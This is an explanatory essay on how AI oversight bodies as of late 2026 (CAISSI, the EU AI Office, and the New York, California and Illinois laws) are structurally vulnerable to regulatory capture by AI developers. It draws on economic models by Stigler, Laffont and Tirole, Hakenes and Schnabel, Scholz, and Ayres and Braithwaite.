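# Structural vulnerabilities to regulatory capture in AI oversight

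## What regulatory capture is and who oversees AI today

Regulatory capture occurs when industry influence on those who make or enforce the rules leads to policy outcomes against the public interest. The idea comes from economists and political scientists who studied American railways, trucking and similar industries, and noticed that regulators often seemed to work for the companies. In its best-known version, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and runs it mainly for its own benefit. Since about 2023, people on nearly every side of the AI debate have warned of capture, sometimes while arguing for opposite policies.

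AI is an obvious place to look for regulatory capture. A few companies build the most capable models, run many of the safety tests on them, and help write the technical standards. In the United States, six of these companies have just promised the White House that they will hire their own outside auditors. The agencies that oversee them are young and mostly small. None of this proves that industry has captured any regulator, and it is important to use the word "capture" with a definite meaning.

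### Two conditions, both necessary

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024), a paper by researchers at Harvard and the policy institute RAND, adapts a definition of regulatory capture from the social-science literature. Under this definition, a case counts as capture only if the policy outcome both goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers.

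Suppose engineers at an AI company tell a government testing team that its hacking test understates what a model can do because the test gives the model no tools. The team fixes the test. The company has influenced the government in a way that benefits the public. Wei and colleagues consider some participation of this kind inevitable and desirable, since companies have expertise that officials lack.

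Suppose that legislators, with no company lobbying them, write a law that covers only models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, and a dangerous model is later trained with slightly less. The law is bad, but it is not an example of regulatory capture, because nobody in the industry contributed to the mistake.

Capture can make regulation too strict or too lax. In Stigler's version, established firms want strict regulation because it keeps rivals out. In American trucking, a standard example, regulation let existing carriers charge higher prices and made it hard for newcomers to enter. Offshore oil drilling had the opposite problem. Before the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010, the US Minerals Management Service gave BP and other companies a blanket exemption from providing environmental impact statements, and some of its scientists said managers overruled them when they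 found a high risk of an accident. Critics called the agency captured because they thought it demanded too little of the whole industry.

One rule can do both. A former congressional staffer suggested to Wei and colleagues that a large company may want the law to require what it already does. The company then spends little more on compliance, while its competitors have to change their practices to match.

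Wei and colleagues point out that most commentators on AI still use "capture" in Stigler's narrow sense, which causes some of the confusion. People who fear that licensing will lock in today's leading labs and people who fear that the labs will be left to regulate themselves are both describing possible capture. Companies also allege capture, and Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some who do so when it serves their interests. The broad definition has the advantage of leaving open which kind of capture is the danger.

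Regulatory capture can produce a weak statute, a strong statute that officials rarely enforce, or an agency whose structure makes it easy to influence. Companies lobby, make donations and hire former officials. They can also shape what information officials see and which problems officials think worth discussing, or work through academics, journalists and private standard-setters whom officials trust. Sometimes the influence comes from little more than a shared background or officials' high regard for technical people. Capture can occur without bribery, even when officials act in good faith.

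The definition depends on "the public interest", which is hard to specify. Wei and colleagues asked policy experts what AI regulation should achieve and collected 14 different goals, from preventing harm to legal certainty. Anyone who alleges capture therefore needs to argue that a particular rule would have been better, and that industry influence, rather than haste, ignorance or honest disagreement, produced the worse one.

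### Vulnerability is easier to show than capture

A structural vulnerability is a lasting feature of an oversight arrangement that makes capture easier, whether or not capture has happened. CAISSI, the US government's AI testing centre, illustrates the difference. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and was previously called CAISI and, before that, the US AI Safety Institute. The mission statement in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* makes it "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government". ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The centre tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. It is also responsible for guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments,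 so the same staff examine the industry's products and defend its interests abroad.

The cooperation has produced more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The May 2026 publication also announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers frequently gave the testers versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which an outsider with an ordinary account could not get.

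But a developer that dislikes the results can presumably decline to renew a voluntary agreement, which gives a tester who depends on renewal some reason to avoid offending it. This makes the arrangement vulnerable to capture. Showing that capture had occurred would require evidence that the centre softened a finding or dropped a test because a developer objected, and that the public was worse off as a result. NIST's announcement contains no such evidence, though an agency's own press release would be unlikely to disclose it.

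Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that industry has already captured AI policy. Most of the experts they interviewed in early 2024 did not think this had happened in the US. The rules have multiplied since then, so the question is worth revisiting for each oversight body.

### Developers, evaluations, audits and standards

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines the term by computing power, applying it to anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting both the original run and later fine-tuning. Most of the heavier duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, also had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

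An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. A tester might give the model a set of hacking problems inside a sealed-off computer network and count how many it solves. An evaluation is self-reported when the developer designs the test, runs it and reports the result. A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that does the testing.

An audit is a check on the developer. The auditor compares what the company did with stated criteria, which may come from a law or the company's own safety policy, and issues a finding that other people rely on. A developer whose model turns out to be alarmingly good at hacking may still pass the audit because it found the danger, reported it and put in place the safeguards it had promised.

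A standard is a written specification of how to do something, usually drafted by a committee, so that different people can do it the same way and compare results. Companies can often ignore a standard, but once a law refers to it, the committee has in effect written part of the law.

### Where AI oversight looks weak

Capture theory directs attention to four features of the present arrangements.

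Regulators rely on AI developers for expertise and access because the developers have the models, the computers that run them and many of the people who understand them. Economists call this information asymmetry, meaning that the regulated firm knows things about its product that the regulator does not know and cannot easily find out. If officials want to learn whether an unreleased model could help someone make a biological weapon, they generally have to start by asking the company. Cutting off contact with the industry would leave officials knowing even less.

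Industry also plays a large part in writing standards and voluntary frameworks, which are safety commitments that companies make without a legal duty to do so. CAISI's tasks include helping industry develop voluntary standards. Voluntary commitments can later become law. In the amended RAISE Act's findings, New York's legislators noted that the major developers had already adopted published safety frameworks as an industry best practice. The act makes such frameworks compulsory for large developers, which must each describe how they incorporate, among other things, "industry consensus best practices". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul had objected that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the amendments brought the act into line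 with California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

So a practice that developers began voluntarily has become the template for law in two large states. That could be sensible, since lawmakers often do well to start from something that already works. It also makes the frameworks enforceable. In New York, a large developer that breaks its own framework will risk a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations. However, the developer still writes the framework, so it can reduce its risk of a penalty by promising less.

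Auditors are a third concern, because the companies they examine may choose and pay them. In late September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an agreement with President Trump covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described the agreement as voluntary. In December the companies settled dates with a White House task force chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Each is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The pledges remain voluntary and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). An outside auditor may well catch things that an internal team would miss or excuse, but one who hopes for next year's contract also has a motive to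 keep the client happy.

Finally, small agencies face a few very large firms. In September 2026, a little over three months before the law takes effect, New York's AI oversight office had just made its first full-time hire (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The state has since strengthened enforcement somewhat. Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026). Capture theory has long explained this imbalance. A company with billions at stake in one clause will pay people to work on it full time, while each member of the public has only a small stake and will probably never hear of the clause.

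### Who oversees frontier AI in December 2026

The European Union's main AI law is the AI Act. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the Act, while authorities in each member state deal mostly with the products and uses that companies build on AI. Britain's AI Security Institute is a government research body with no statutory powers over developers. In the United States, the federal government relies mainly on voluntary agreements for frontier safety, and the binding rules come from the states. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's laws start in 2027 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). Illinois goes further than the other two on auditing and will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to "Illinois Raises the Bar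 on Frontier AI" by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026).

| Overseer | Are its powers binding? | Where its information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Yes: it can demand documents, test models and seek fines | Developers' documents, plus its own requests and tests |
| EU national authorities | Yes, mainly over AI products and uses | Providers' technical files, plus inspections and complaints |
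| CAISSI (US federal) | No: it works through voluntary agreements | Its own tests, often on models that developers supply |
| UK AI Security Institute | No: developers cooperate by choice | Its own research and tests, often with access that developers grant |
| California | Yes, since January 2026 | Developers' publications and incident reports, plus whistleblowers |
| New York | Yes, from 1 January 2027 | Developers' filings and incident reports, plus reports from the public |
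| Illinois | Yes, from 2027 | Developers' reports, plus independent audits from 2028 |

Most of the bodies in the table lack either legal force or independent knowledge of the models. CAISI and the British institute test models themselves but cannot compel a developer to hand one over. The American states can punish a developer for filing a false report, but they depend heavily on that developer's account of its own models. New York's office will receive incident reports and summaries of risk assessments, which is much more than it had before, but the act's reporting rules do not give it models to test. The EU AI Office is the only body in the table with legal powers both to demand information and to run its own tests on frontier models. How often it uses those powers matters more than the fact that it has them.

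Money from the industry does not always carry the same risk, either. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), New York will charge large developers proportionate shares of the full cost of administering its law. A company unhappy with a hired auditor can usually find another, but a developer that dislikes the office's decisions cannot take its money elsewhere, because it has to pay its share to operate a frontier model in the state and the office can pursue it for what it owes.

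### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Economists can use formal models to work out when a regulator that depends on a firm for information will treat it leniently, but the results depend on assumptions about what each side wants, which may not fit AI. Legal texts specify who must disclose what, and to whom, but not what officials do with the information. The records of agencies and outside evaluators are better for that, since they sometimes show who had access to a model, who paid for the work, and who could edit the findings before publication.

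Experiments come closest to isolating a cause. If researchers change only how auditors are paid, they can attribute a difference in audit findings to that change, at least in the industry they studied. Case histories from aviation, banking and medicines let investigators follow delegated oversight over many years, sometimes all the way to the harm, but people are more likely to write up failures than successes. Studies of lobbying and other influence can document what AI companies asked for and how they pursued it. This evidence bears on the second condition of capture, but establishing the first still requires an argument that the public got a worse rule.

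## Theory: why depending on firms for information weakens a regulator

Suppose a rule would cost five AI companies $100 million each and save 100 million people $10 each. The public would gain twice what the companies lose, but each company has ten million times as much at stake as each person, and therefore much more reason to organise. The economist Mancur Olson worked out this logic in 1965, and Stigler built his account of regulation on it. Engstrom (2013) calls the result a structural problem, because unequal stakes let some interests win systematically. The public does not always lose, though. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) recounts how some consumer groups became powerful in the 1970s and economists moved to a softer view, in which officials arbitrate between competing interests.

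Better organisation explains why companies turn up in greater numbers, but not why an official with legal powers would give way to them. Two economic models offer explanations based on what the official knows or does not know.

### An official who knows and keeps quiet

Laffont and Tirole's 1991 model includes a firm, an agency and Congress. Congress wants the best overall result but has no time to study the firm, so it relies on the agency. The firm knows how efficient it is. The agency may or may not find this out, depending on its budget. It cannot forge evidence, but it can hide what it finds and report that the search failed.

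A hypothetical example shows how an efficient firm can gain by passing itself off as inefficient. Congress reimburses the firm for a project that, before any effort to cut costs, would cost $100 million if the firm is inefficient and $98 million if it is efficient. Cutting costs by *x* million dollars takes effort that the managers value at *x*²/20 million dollars. Congress asks an inefficient firm to cut $10 million and pays it $5 million to compensate for the effort. An efficient firm posing as inefficient can reach the same $90 million target by cutting only $8 million, which takes effort worth $3.2 million, so it keeps the other $1.8 million of the payment.

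If the agency reveals the truth, Congress stops overpaying and the $1.8 million disappears. The firm will therefore spend up to that amount on the agency's silence. It need not hand over cash. Laffont and Tirole list the hope of a later job, personal friendships, campaign money for politicians with influence over the agency, and simply not criticising the agency in public. (In later work, DeChiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, find that a firm may prefer the job to the bribe, since everyone can see that it rewards leniency.)

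Favours are wasteful, and some officials dislike accepting them. Say the firm has to spend 1 + λ dollars to give the agency something it values at one dollar. Write Φ for the firm's gain from secrecy, *s*₁ for the agency's income when it produces the evidence, and *s*₀ for its income when it reports nothing. The agency will be honest if

(1 + λ)(*s*₁ − *s*₀) ≥ Φ

The reward for honesty, *s*₁ − *s*₀, must be at least Φ/(1 + λ), which is the most the firm's favours can be worth to the agency. If each dollar of favours costs the firm $1.50, the reward in the example must be at least $1.2 million.

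| Case | Firm's gain from secrecy | Cost of $1 of favours | Reward needed for honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient firm has a $2 million cost advantage | $1.8 million | $1.50 | $1.20 million |
| Advantage grows to $4 million | $3.2 million | $1.50 | $2.13 million |
| $4 million advantage, favours harder to deliver | $3.2 million | $3.00 | $1.07 million |
| $4 million advantage, target cut lowered to $6 million | $1.6 million | $1.50 | $1.07 million |

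The cost advantage is the information gap, because the firm knows it and Congress does not. When it doubles, the required reward rises by more than three quarters. Ethics rules can lower the reward by making favours more expensive to deliver. Congress can also demand less of firms that say they are inefficient, which leaves efficient firms less to gain from pretending. But a firm that really is inefficient then stops economising at $94 million, when it could have reached $90 million.

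In Laffont and Tirole's solution, Congress pays the reward and also lowers the target, so nobody trades favours. The public is still worse off than it would be with an agency nobody could influence. Investigators who look for capture by looking for bribes can miss this harm, since the government may have kept the agency's record clean by weakening the rules in advance.

The model is also biased against groups that want disclosure. The agency's only power is to hide information from Congress, so a group that benefits from an informed Congress gains nothing by buying the agency's help. Consumers therefore have no influence, even when they organise. Environmentalists can have some, but adding them as a rival interest group does not automatically offset the industry's influence. An uninformed Congress orders less of a polluting product, so environmentalists may also gain from keeping Congress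 uninformed. If they do, their pressure raises the firm's profit.

### An official who does not know and keeps quiet

In *Regulatory Capture by Sophistication*, Hakenes and Schnabel (2013) model capture without favours. The official wants to make the right decision but also wants to look clever.

In a simple example, a bank is equally likely to be good or bad, and only the bank knows which. Tighter regulation costs society 4.4 units, and a crisis at a loosely regulated bank costs 10. Under loose regulation, the chance of a crisis is 20% for a good bank and 80% for a bad one. The official should therefore leave the bank alone only if the chance that it is good is at least 60%. Because that chance starts at 50%, the bank will face tighter regulation unless it can persuade the official that it is likely enough to be good.

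Hakenes and Schnabel model arguments as balls in an urn. Green balls are evidence against tighter regulation and red balls are evidence for it. A good bank's urn is 80% green and a bad bank's is 20% green. The bank pays for each draw, throws back any ball it does not like, and shows the official one ball. Even a bad bank finds a green ball if it keeps drawing, so a green ball is weak evidence. If the official accepts any green ball, seeing one raises the chance that the bank is good from 50% to only 51.5%.

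Each ball also has a complexity between 0 and 1, and the bank can understand anything up to 0.7. An official who understands everything can insist on arguments with a complexity above 0.432. Fewer balls then qualify, so a good bank needs about five draws on average and a bad one about nineteen. More bad banks give up, and an acceptable argument raises the official's confidence that the bank is good to 60%.

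If half the officials can understand arguments only up to 0.5, this does no harm by itself. An official who admits the limitation can accept simpler arguments, from 0.232 to 0.5. This range is as wide as before, the same banks find it worthwhile to argue, and the decisions are equally good.

Officials have a reason to accept arguments they don't understand when their future salary depends on seeming expert. A fully skilled official would either accept a complex argument or refute it, so rejecting one without a refutation reveals a lack of skill. Less skilled officials therefore accept it. This lets a bank present complex evidence that actually counts against it, in the hope that the official can't understand it. As banks become more sophisticated, less skilled officials make worse decisions, until the banks they approve are hardly better than banks picked at random.

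Hakenes and Schnabel had in mind the period before the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators let banks use their own internal risk models to calculate how much capital they needed. Some banks ended up with capital of about 2% of their assets. Hakenes and Schnabel's model offers an explanation for why nobody objected, but does not test it. Its numbers are chosen to illustrate the mechanism, and the regulators may have sincerely believed in the risk models.

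### What should be dangerous in AI oversight

The most obvious danger is that a developer can gain so much from an official's silence. Suppose a government tester finds a flaw in an unreleased model, and fixing it would delay the release and cost the developer $60 million. Even if the developer had to spend $20 to give the official $1 of benefit, Laffont and Tirole's condition would require a reward of $3 million for reporting the flaw, which no civil service pays. An official on a flat salary gets no such reward, so honesty depends on conscience, the risk of exposure and how hard it is for the company to return a favour. These protections are real, but they do not get stronger as the developer's revenue grows.

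The risk of capture also depends on how many people have the information. In the theoretical model, Congress hears about the firm only from the agency. If a second team has run the same test and will publish the results, the firm gains little by paying the first team to keep quiet. The concern is therefore with arrangements in which one agency sees the AI model and nobody else sees the results.

AI testing resembles the urn in Hakenes and Schnabel's model, because a developer can run a safety test many times, with different prompts and settings, and describe only the runs that went well. In their model, the official learns less from an argument as it becomes cheaper to produce, and running another test on an AI system is often cheap. A duty to report *every* run would help, because the developer could no longer leave out the runs that went badly.

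Long, technical safety arguments carry a similar risk, especially when the officials who read them may later want jobs in AI. A crude rule, such as New York's computing threshold, is much harder to dispute. Hakenes and Schnabel suggest that banking regulators keep a simple minimum requirement in addition to the sophisticated ones, and the same approach might work for AI.

Finally, the government's ability to refuse a firm matters. In Laffont and Tirole's model, when Congress can do without an inefficient firm entirely, an efficient firm gains nothing by pretending to be inefficient, so it has no reason to buy the regulator's silence. An AI overseer that could refuse a release until it had seen convincing evidence would be in a somewhat similar position, unlike one that tests models only at the developer's invitation.

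Both models fit AI developers imperfectly because they assume that the firm knows the truth about itself. A developer may not know whether its AI system is dangerous. It has the best means of finding out but can choose not to, and neither model covers that choice.

### Capture that makes rules stricter

The discussion so far has concerned firms that want weaker regulation. Metcalf, in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), worries more about powerful organisations using safety rules to enrich themselves unjustly. Metcalf argues that AI safety has enormous potential for this kind of capture, that few people have described the problem in detail, and that the resulting rules would cause various harms and injustices.

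Dependence on firms for information makes Metcalf's worry more plausible. To judge whether a licensing rule is worth having, an official needs to know what it would cost both large developers and start-ups. A large developer knows its own costs and has an incentive to describe a rule it can easily afford as the responsible minimum. Broad public support for AI safety gives the proposal respectable allies. The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists who supported bans on selling alcohol out of conviction, while bootleggers supported them for profit.

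A rule can benefit Google and also prevent a disaster, so the story of the bootleggers and Baptists does not show that the Baptists were wrong. Anyone who calls such a rule capture still needs a better rule to compare it with.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, draws the much broader conclusion that new technology should mostly be left to general law on fraud, contracts and injury, because large technology firms are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them. This conclusion is too quick because capture varies in severity. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than with no regulation or calls for replacing the whole regime, from weak capture, in which industry influence makes regulation less useful but still better than nothing. Only strong capture is a reason to scrap the rules, and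 the two information models give no reason to expect it everywhere.

### The case for listening to firms anyway

An agency that refused to hear from developers would probably write bad rules, even though it would avoid these problems. Even in Hakenes and Schnabel's pessimistic model, a bank's arguments are informative when the official understands them or will admit to not understanding them. The official can then spare some good banks a costly and unnecessary burden.

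Tai goes further in *Regulatory Capture and Quality* (2017), arguing that some openness to influence is useful. Good information is expensive to produce, and a company has no reason to pay for it unless it might change an official's mind. In Tai's model, the government does best with an official who starts out more hostile to the industry than the government is, but whom the industry can win over with work that improves the policy. Tai illustrates the idea with two rulemakings at the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

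For AI this would favour sceptical officials who read what the developers send them. Tai's "capture" may not deserve the name, since the usual definition excludes influence that leaves the public better off. The argument also works only if officials can tell good research from research that is merely impressive, and Hakenes and Schnabel's weaker officials lack that ability. An agency with its own experts therefore still needs information from industry, but their expertise lets it use that information safely.

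### Carpenter's standard of proof

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, has argued for years that people diagnose capture too easily. Carpenter and Moss set three requirements for the diagnosis. The accuser must give a defeasible account of the public interest, meaning one that others can contest and that could turn out to be wrong. The accuser must then show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's. Finally, the accuser must show that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

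Carpenter and Moss accept that their demanding requirement of intent may miss some real cases of capture, but they think false alarms are currently much more common. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would come to see things the railways' way. The letter is evidence only of what Olney expected the commission to do, but scholars have quoted it ever since as evidence of capture.

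The two models give reasons to expect trouble where secrecy is valuable and officials lack the expertise they need but, much like Olney, they do not show that any occurred. Carpenter and Moss also doubt that formal models of this type fit the kinds of capture that matter most for policy.

Theorists have to define the public interest in order to model it, so their work offers some candidate definitions. Laffont and Tirole add up the gains to consumers, the firm and the agency. People need not accept that sum for AI, where they disagree about how much delay is worth accepting to avoid a small chance of catastrophe. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests using the purposes that legislators put into statutes as a benchmark. That could work for New York's new law, but it is less useful for voluntary federal testing.

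Evidence of the shift and the intent has to come from records. For a government testing centre, the useful records would be the draft report as it stood before the developer saw it, the final version, and whatever the developer wrote to the testers in between.

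## Theory: tripartism as an answer to the conflict between cooperation and capture

Regulators can often achieve more by working with companies than by fighting them, but the conditions that help the two sides cooperate also make capture easier. The law professor Ian Ayres and the sociologist John Braithwaite set out this dilemma in *Tripartism* (1991) and again in their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Their answer, tripartism, is to give a public-interest group many of the same powers as the regulator.

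A 1986 study of 96 Australian business regulators by Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky provides part of the evidence for the dilemma. Agencies were more likely to cooperate with companies, rather than prosecute them, if the agencies regulated few companies, dealt with a single industry, regularly sent the same inspectors to the same companies, and had many inspectors who came from the industry. A third of the agencies had not prosecuted anyone in three years.

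These findings have two plausible explanations. The agencies may have been cooperating sensibly, since people who expect to meet again have good reason to treat each other well, or the companies may have won the inspectors over. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that both theories predict the same four correlations. A related study, on data they call highly speculative, found corruption more likely in agencies that had close relations with the industry and also punished it regularly. This makes sense because companies have no reason to bribe an inspector for leniency if the inspector never punishes anyone.

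The usual defences against capture are to rotate inspectors, limit their discretion, and have one agency cover many industries. All of these make cooperation harder. A new inspector may not honour a predecessor's promises, and an inspector who must follow the rulebook cannot accept a cheaper method that would cut more pollution.

Frontier AI oversight has several of the features described in the Australian study. The US government's testing centre deals with a handful of companies in one industry and meets them again whenever they have a new model to test.

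### Why repeated contact helps

In *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, Scholz (1984) used a simple game to explain how self-interested companies and regulators could come to cooperate. A company chooses whether to comply with a pollution law or evade it, and the agency chooses whether to be flexible or enforce every rule strictly. The table gives the pollution removed each year and what the company pays.

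| | Agency is flexible | Agency is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Company complies | 100 tons; $2 million | 125 tons; $4 million |
| Company evades | 50 tons; $1 million | 75 tons; $3 million |

Two cases in California suggested some of these numbers. In one, a company and its regulator agreed on changes to production that cut emissions more than the legally required scrubber would have, at much lower cost. In the other, the company fought a similar rule for years, then installed the smallest scrubber the law allowed and ran it as inefficiently as it could. The figures for these two cases are rough estimates, and the other two outcomes are hypothetical.

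If the company and the agency meet only once, they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each has a reason not to cooperate. Evading saves the company $1 million whatever the agency does, and being strict removes another 25 tons whatever the company does. So the company evades, the agency is strict, and they remove 75 tons for $3 million, although they could have removed 100 tons for $2 million by cooperating.

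Repeated meetings allow the agency to play "tit for tat". It starts out flexible, and from then on it is flexible if the company complied last year and strict if the company evaded. Let *w*, the discount parameter, be what a dollar next year is worth to the company today, allowing for the chance that there will be no next round. In millions of dollars, a company that always complies pays

2 + 2*w* + 2*w*² + … = 2/(1 − *w*)

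and a company that always evades pays

1 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 1 + 3*w*/(1 − *w*)

Multiplying both by 1 − *w* shows that complying costs no more than evading if 2 ≤ 1 + 2*w*, that is, if *w* is at least one half. The threshold is the same for evading every other year, because the company then pays $1 million and then $4 million instead of $2 million twice. Scholz also shows that a company that has already evaded does better by returning to compliance if *w* is above one half.

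For a typical industrial company with a 20% cost of capital, Scholz puts *w* at about 0.8, well above the threshold. But this assumes the game will almost certainly continue. If there were only an even chance of another round, *w* would fall to 0.4 and evasion would become the better strategy. Rotating inspectors could have this effect if each new one knew nothing about the company's past conduct. An AI developer might also have a low *w* if it thought beating its rivals by a few months mattered more than anything a regulator could do to it later.

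Tit for tat also requires a credible threat of punishment. Ayres and Braithwaite arrange an agency's options in an "enforcement pyramid", with persuasion at the bottom, penalties in the middle, and loss of the company's licence to operate at the top. The agency starts near the bottom, moves up if the company resists, and moves down if it improves. They argue that an agency with severe penalties available will rarely need to use them. An agency that works only through voluntary agreements can do little more than persuade.

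### What a captured agency does differently

Ayres and Braithwaite extend the game by letting the company lobby the agency until it starts to care about the company's interests. They represent capture by a number α between 0 and 1:

agency's payoff = α × (company's payoff) + (1 − α) × (public's payoff)

Suppose removing a ton of pollution is worth $40,000 to the public, so 25 tons are worth $1 million. When a company evades, a flexible response costs the public $1 million more than a strict one but saves the company $2 million. If the agency gives weight α to the company's savings and 1 − α to the public's loss, it will let the company off when 2α ≥ 1 − α, or α ≥ 1/3. A company that knows the agency will do this can evade every year.

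The same concern for the company can make the agency more reasonable. An agency that cares only about pollution is tempted to let a company develop a better production process and then demand the scrubber as well. Adding the scrubber gains the public $1 million but costs the company $2 million, so an agency with α above one third would not demand it.

Capture can therefore lead to quite different results, and Ayres and Braithwaite separate three forms:

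| Form of capture | Before | After | Pollution removed | Company's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inefficient | Both cooperate | Company evades, agency is flexible | Falls from 100 to 50 tons | Falls from $2 million to $1 million |
| Zero-sum | Company evades, agency is strict | Company evades, agency is flexible | Falls from 75 to 50 tons | Falls from $3 million to $1 million |
| Efficient | Company evades, agency is strict | Both cooperate | Rises from 75 to 100 tons | Falls from $3 million to $2 million |

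"Zero-sum" is a slightly misleading name, because the company's gain need not equal the public's loss. At $40,000 a ton, the company gains more than the public loses, but above $80,000 a ton the public loses more, which Ayres and Braithwaite think is more likely for pollution. They also object that this form of capture is unfair, because a company that cheats gets an advantage over its law-abiding rivals by harming people who breathe the pollution.

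They welcome efficient capture because everyone gains from it. The agency originally considered only pollution and ignored what its demands cost the company, which is also part of society. Efficient capture, like the influence Tai defends, would not count as capture on the usual definition.

Ayres and Braithwaite conclude that capture is desirable up to α = 0.5, where the agency gives equal weight to the company and the public. This seems too generous, because in the example an agency with α = 0.4 would already let the company evade, and a profit-maximising company would take advantage. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that a company able to get either efficient or zero-sum capture will choose to evade. Their ideal is *mutual* capture, in which the company also gives the public's interests equal weight and would therefore comply. They hope that professional norms will help too, if regulators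 learn to disapprove both of colleagues who harass cooperative companies and of colleagues who go easy on cheats.

### Three rights for a public-interest group

Norms are a weak defence if only the agency and the company know what happened between them. Tripartism gives a public-interest group and all its members access to all the information the agency has. The group also takes part in negotiations between the agency and the company, and it can sue or prosecute on the same terms as the agency.

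Workplace safety is Ayres and Braithwaite's simplest example. An elected union representative would go round the factory with the government inspector, ask questions at the meeting afterwards and receive the inspection report. If the inspector found a dangerous machine and did nothing, the representative could take the company to court. Most Australian states had recently reformed their laws in roughly this direction.

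The group needs the knowledge and motivation to contest how the agency applies the law, but it does not have to be selfless. A trade union looks after its own members, and the book suggests that an association of car rental firms might be a good group to enforce the law on car quality. In the simplest version, the government or a council of such groups picks one group for each area of regulation. The scheme is meant for enforcing existing laws. Ayres and Braithwaite think a single group would be too narrow a base for writing new ones.

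When groups can also sue, the company can no longer evade safely by winning over the agency alone. If the agency and each of *N* groups cost the same amount *L* to win over, the company's cost rises from *L* to (*N* + 1)*L*, while the benefit of evading stays the same. In Scholz's game, a company that moves from cooperation to unpunished evasion saves $1 million a year. If keeping the agency friendly costs $600,000 a year, the company makes a profit. With one equally expensive group involved, it would have to spend $1.2 million and would do better to comply. If the group can't be won over at any price, whatever the company spends on the agency is wasted. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of the American consumer advocate Ralph Nader, whom no sensible company would try to bribe.

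In Laffont and Tirole's model, the company buys the agency's silence. Access to information also helps because that silence is worth much less to the company when a hostile group has the same files.

Tripartism could also help when capture has a less sinister cause: inspectors, like most people, dislike fights. If a public interest group is watching, an inspector who goes easy on a company to avoid a fight will end up in one with the group instead. The inspector can also stay on good terms with the company while imposing a penalty, by pointing out that the group would otherwise go to court.

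Including a group in the negotiations matters because agencies compromise. Suppose the law requires a company to remove 100 tons of pollution, the agency asks for 100, the company offers 70, and they settle on the average, 85. If a group joins and asks for 120, the average rises to about 97, which is closer to the legal requirement. Ayres and Braithwaite estimate that a group as powerful as the company would make the outcome worse only if it started more than twice as far above the legal standard as the company started below it. They think such a high demand is highly implausible, but they do not consider that the company might respond to the group by lowering its opening offer.

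### Who guards the group?

A company that can capture an agency may also be able to capture a public-interest group, and anyone appointed to watch the group would need watching too. Ayres and Braithwaite propose "contestable guardianship", an idea they borrow from economics. A company with no competitors may still keep its prices low if it fears that high prices would attract one. Similarly, the leaders of a public-interest group may stay honest if they know that rivals within the group, or another group, could replace them.

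This does not require the whole public to pay attention. Few workers will read an inspection report on the noticeboard, but it may be enough that some do and make a fuss about anything they dislike. The Australian Federation of Consumer Organizations, which one of the two authors had headed, had representatives on about 50 technical standards committees at a time. It turned down places on many others but asked for their minutes and draft standards, so those committees knew it could still get involved.

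The analogy has limits because truly contestable markets are rare, as Ayres and Braithwaite admit, and setting up a credible rival organisation with its own experts takes money and time. If the government chooses the group, it may also prefer one that causes little trouble. Ayres and Braithwaite would therefore make the choice a matter for democratic politics and withdraw the role from groups that are undemocratic or have lost public support.

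### Objections

A group may be too zealous. In Scholz's game, a group that cares only about pollution would gain another 25 tons by suing a company that had complied. Real groups may also fight because an environmental organisation that becomes conciliatory can lose members and donations. If companies expect a lawsuit whatever they do, they have no reason to comply voluntarily.

Ayres and Braithwaite reply that excluding groups makes them more zealous. A group that cannot tell which companies are complying does best by attacking them all. Groups without real influence also tend to settle for symbolic victories, because they have nothing else to show their members. Ayres and Braithwaite say that powerful bodies such as the Swedish Trade Union Confederation rarely give up practical gains for symbolic ones. A group that sued a company unreasonably would also have to persuade a judge, with both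 the company and the agency giving evidence against it.

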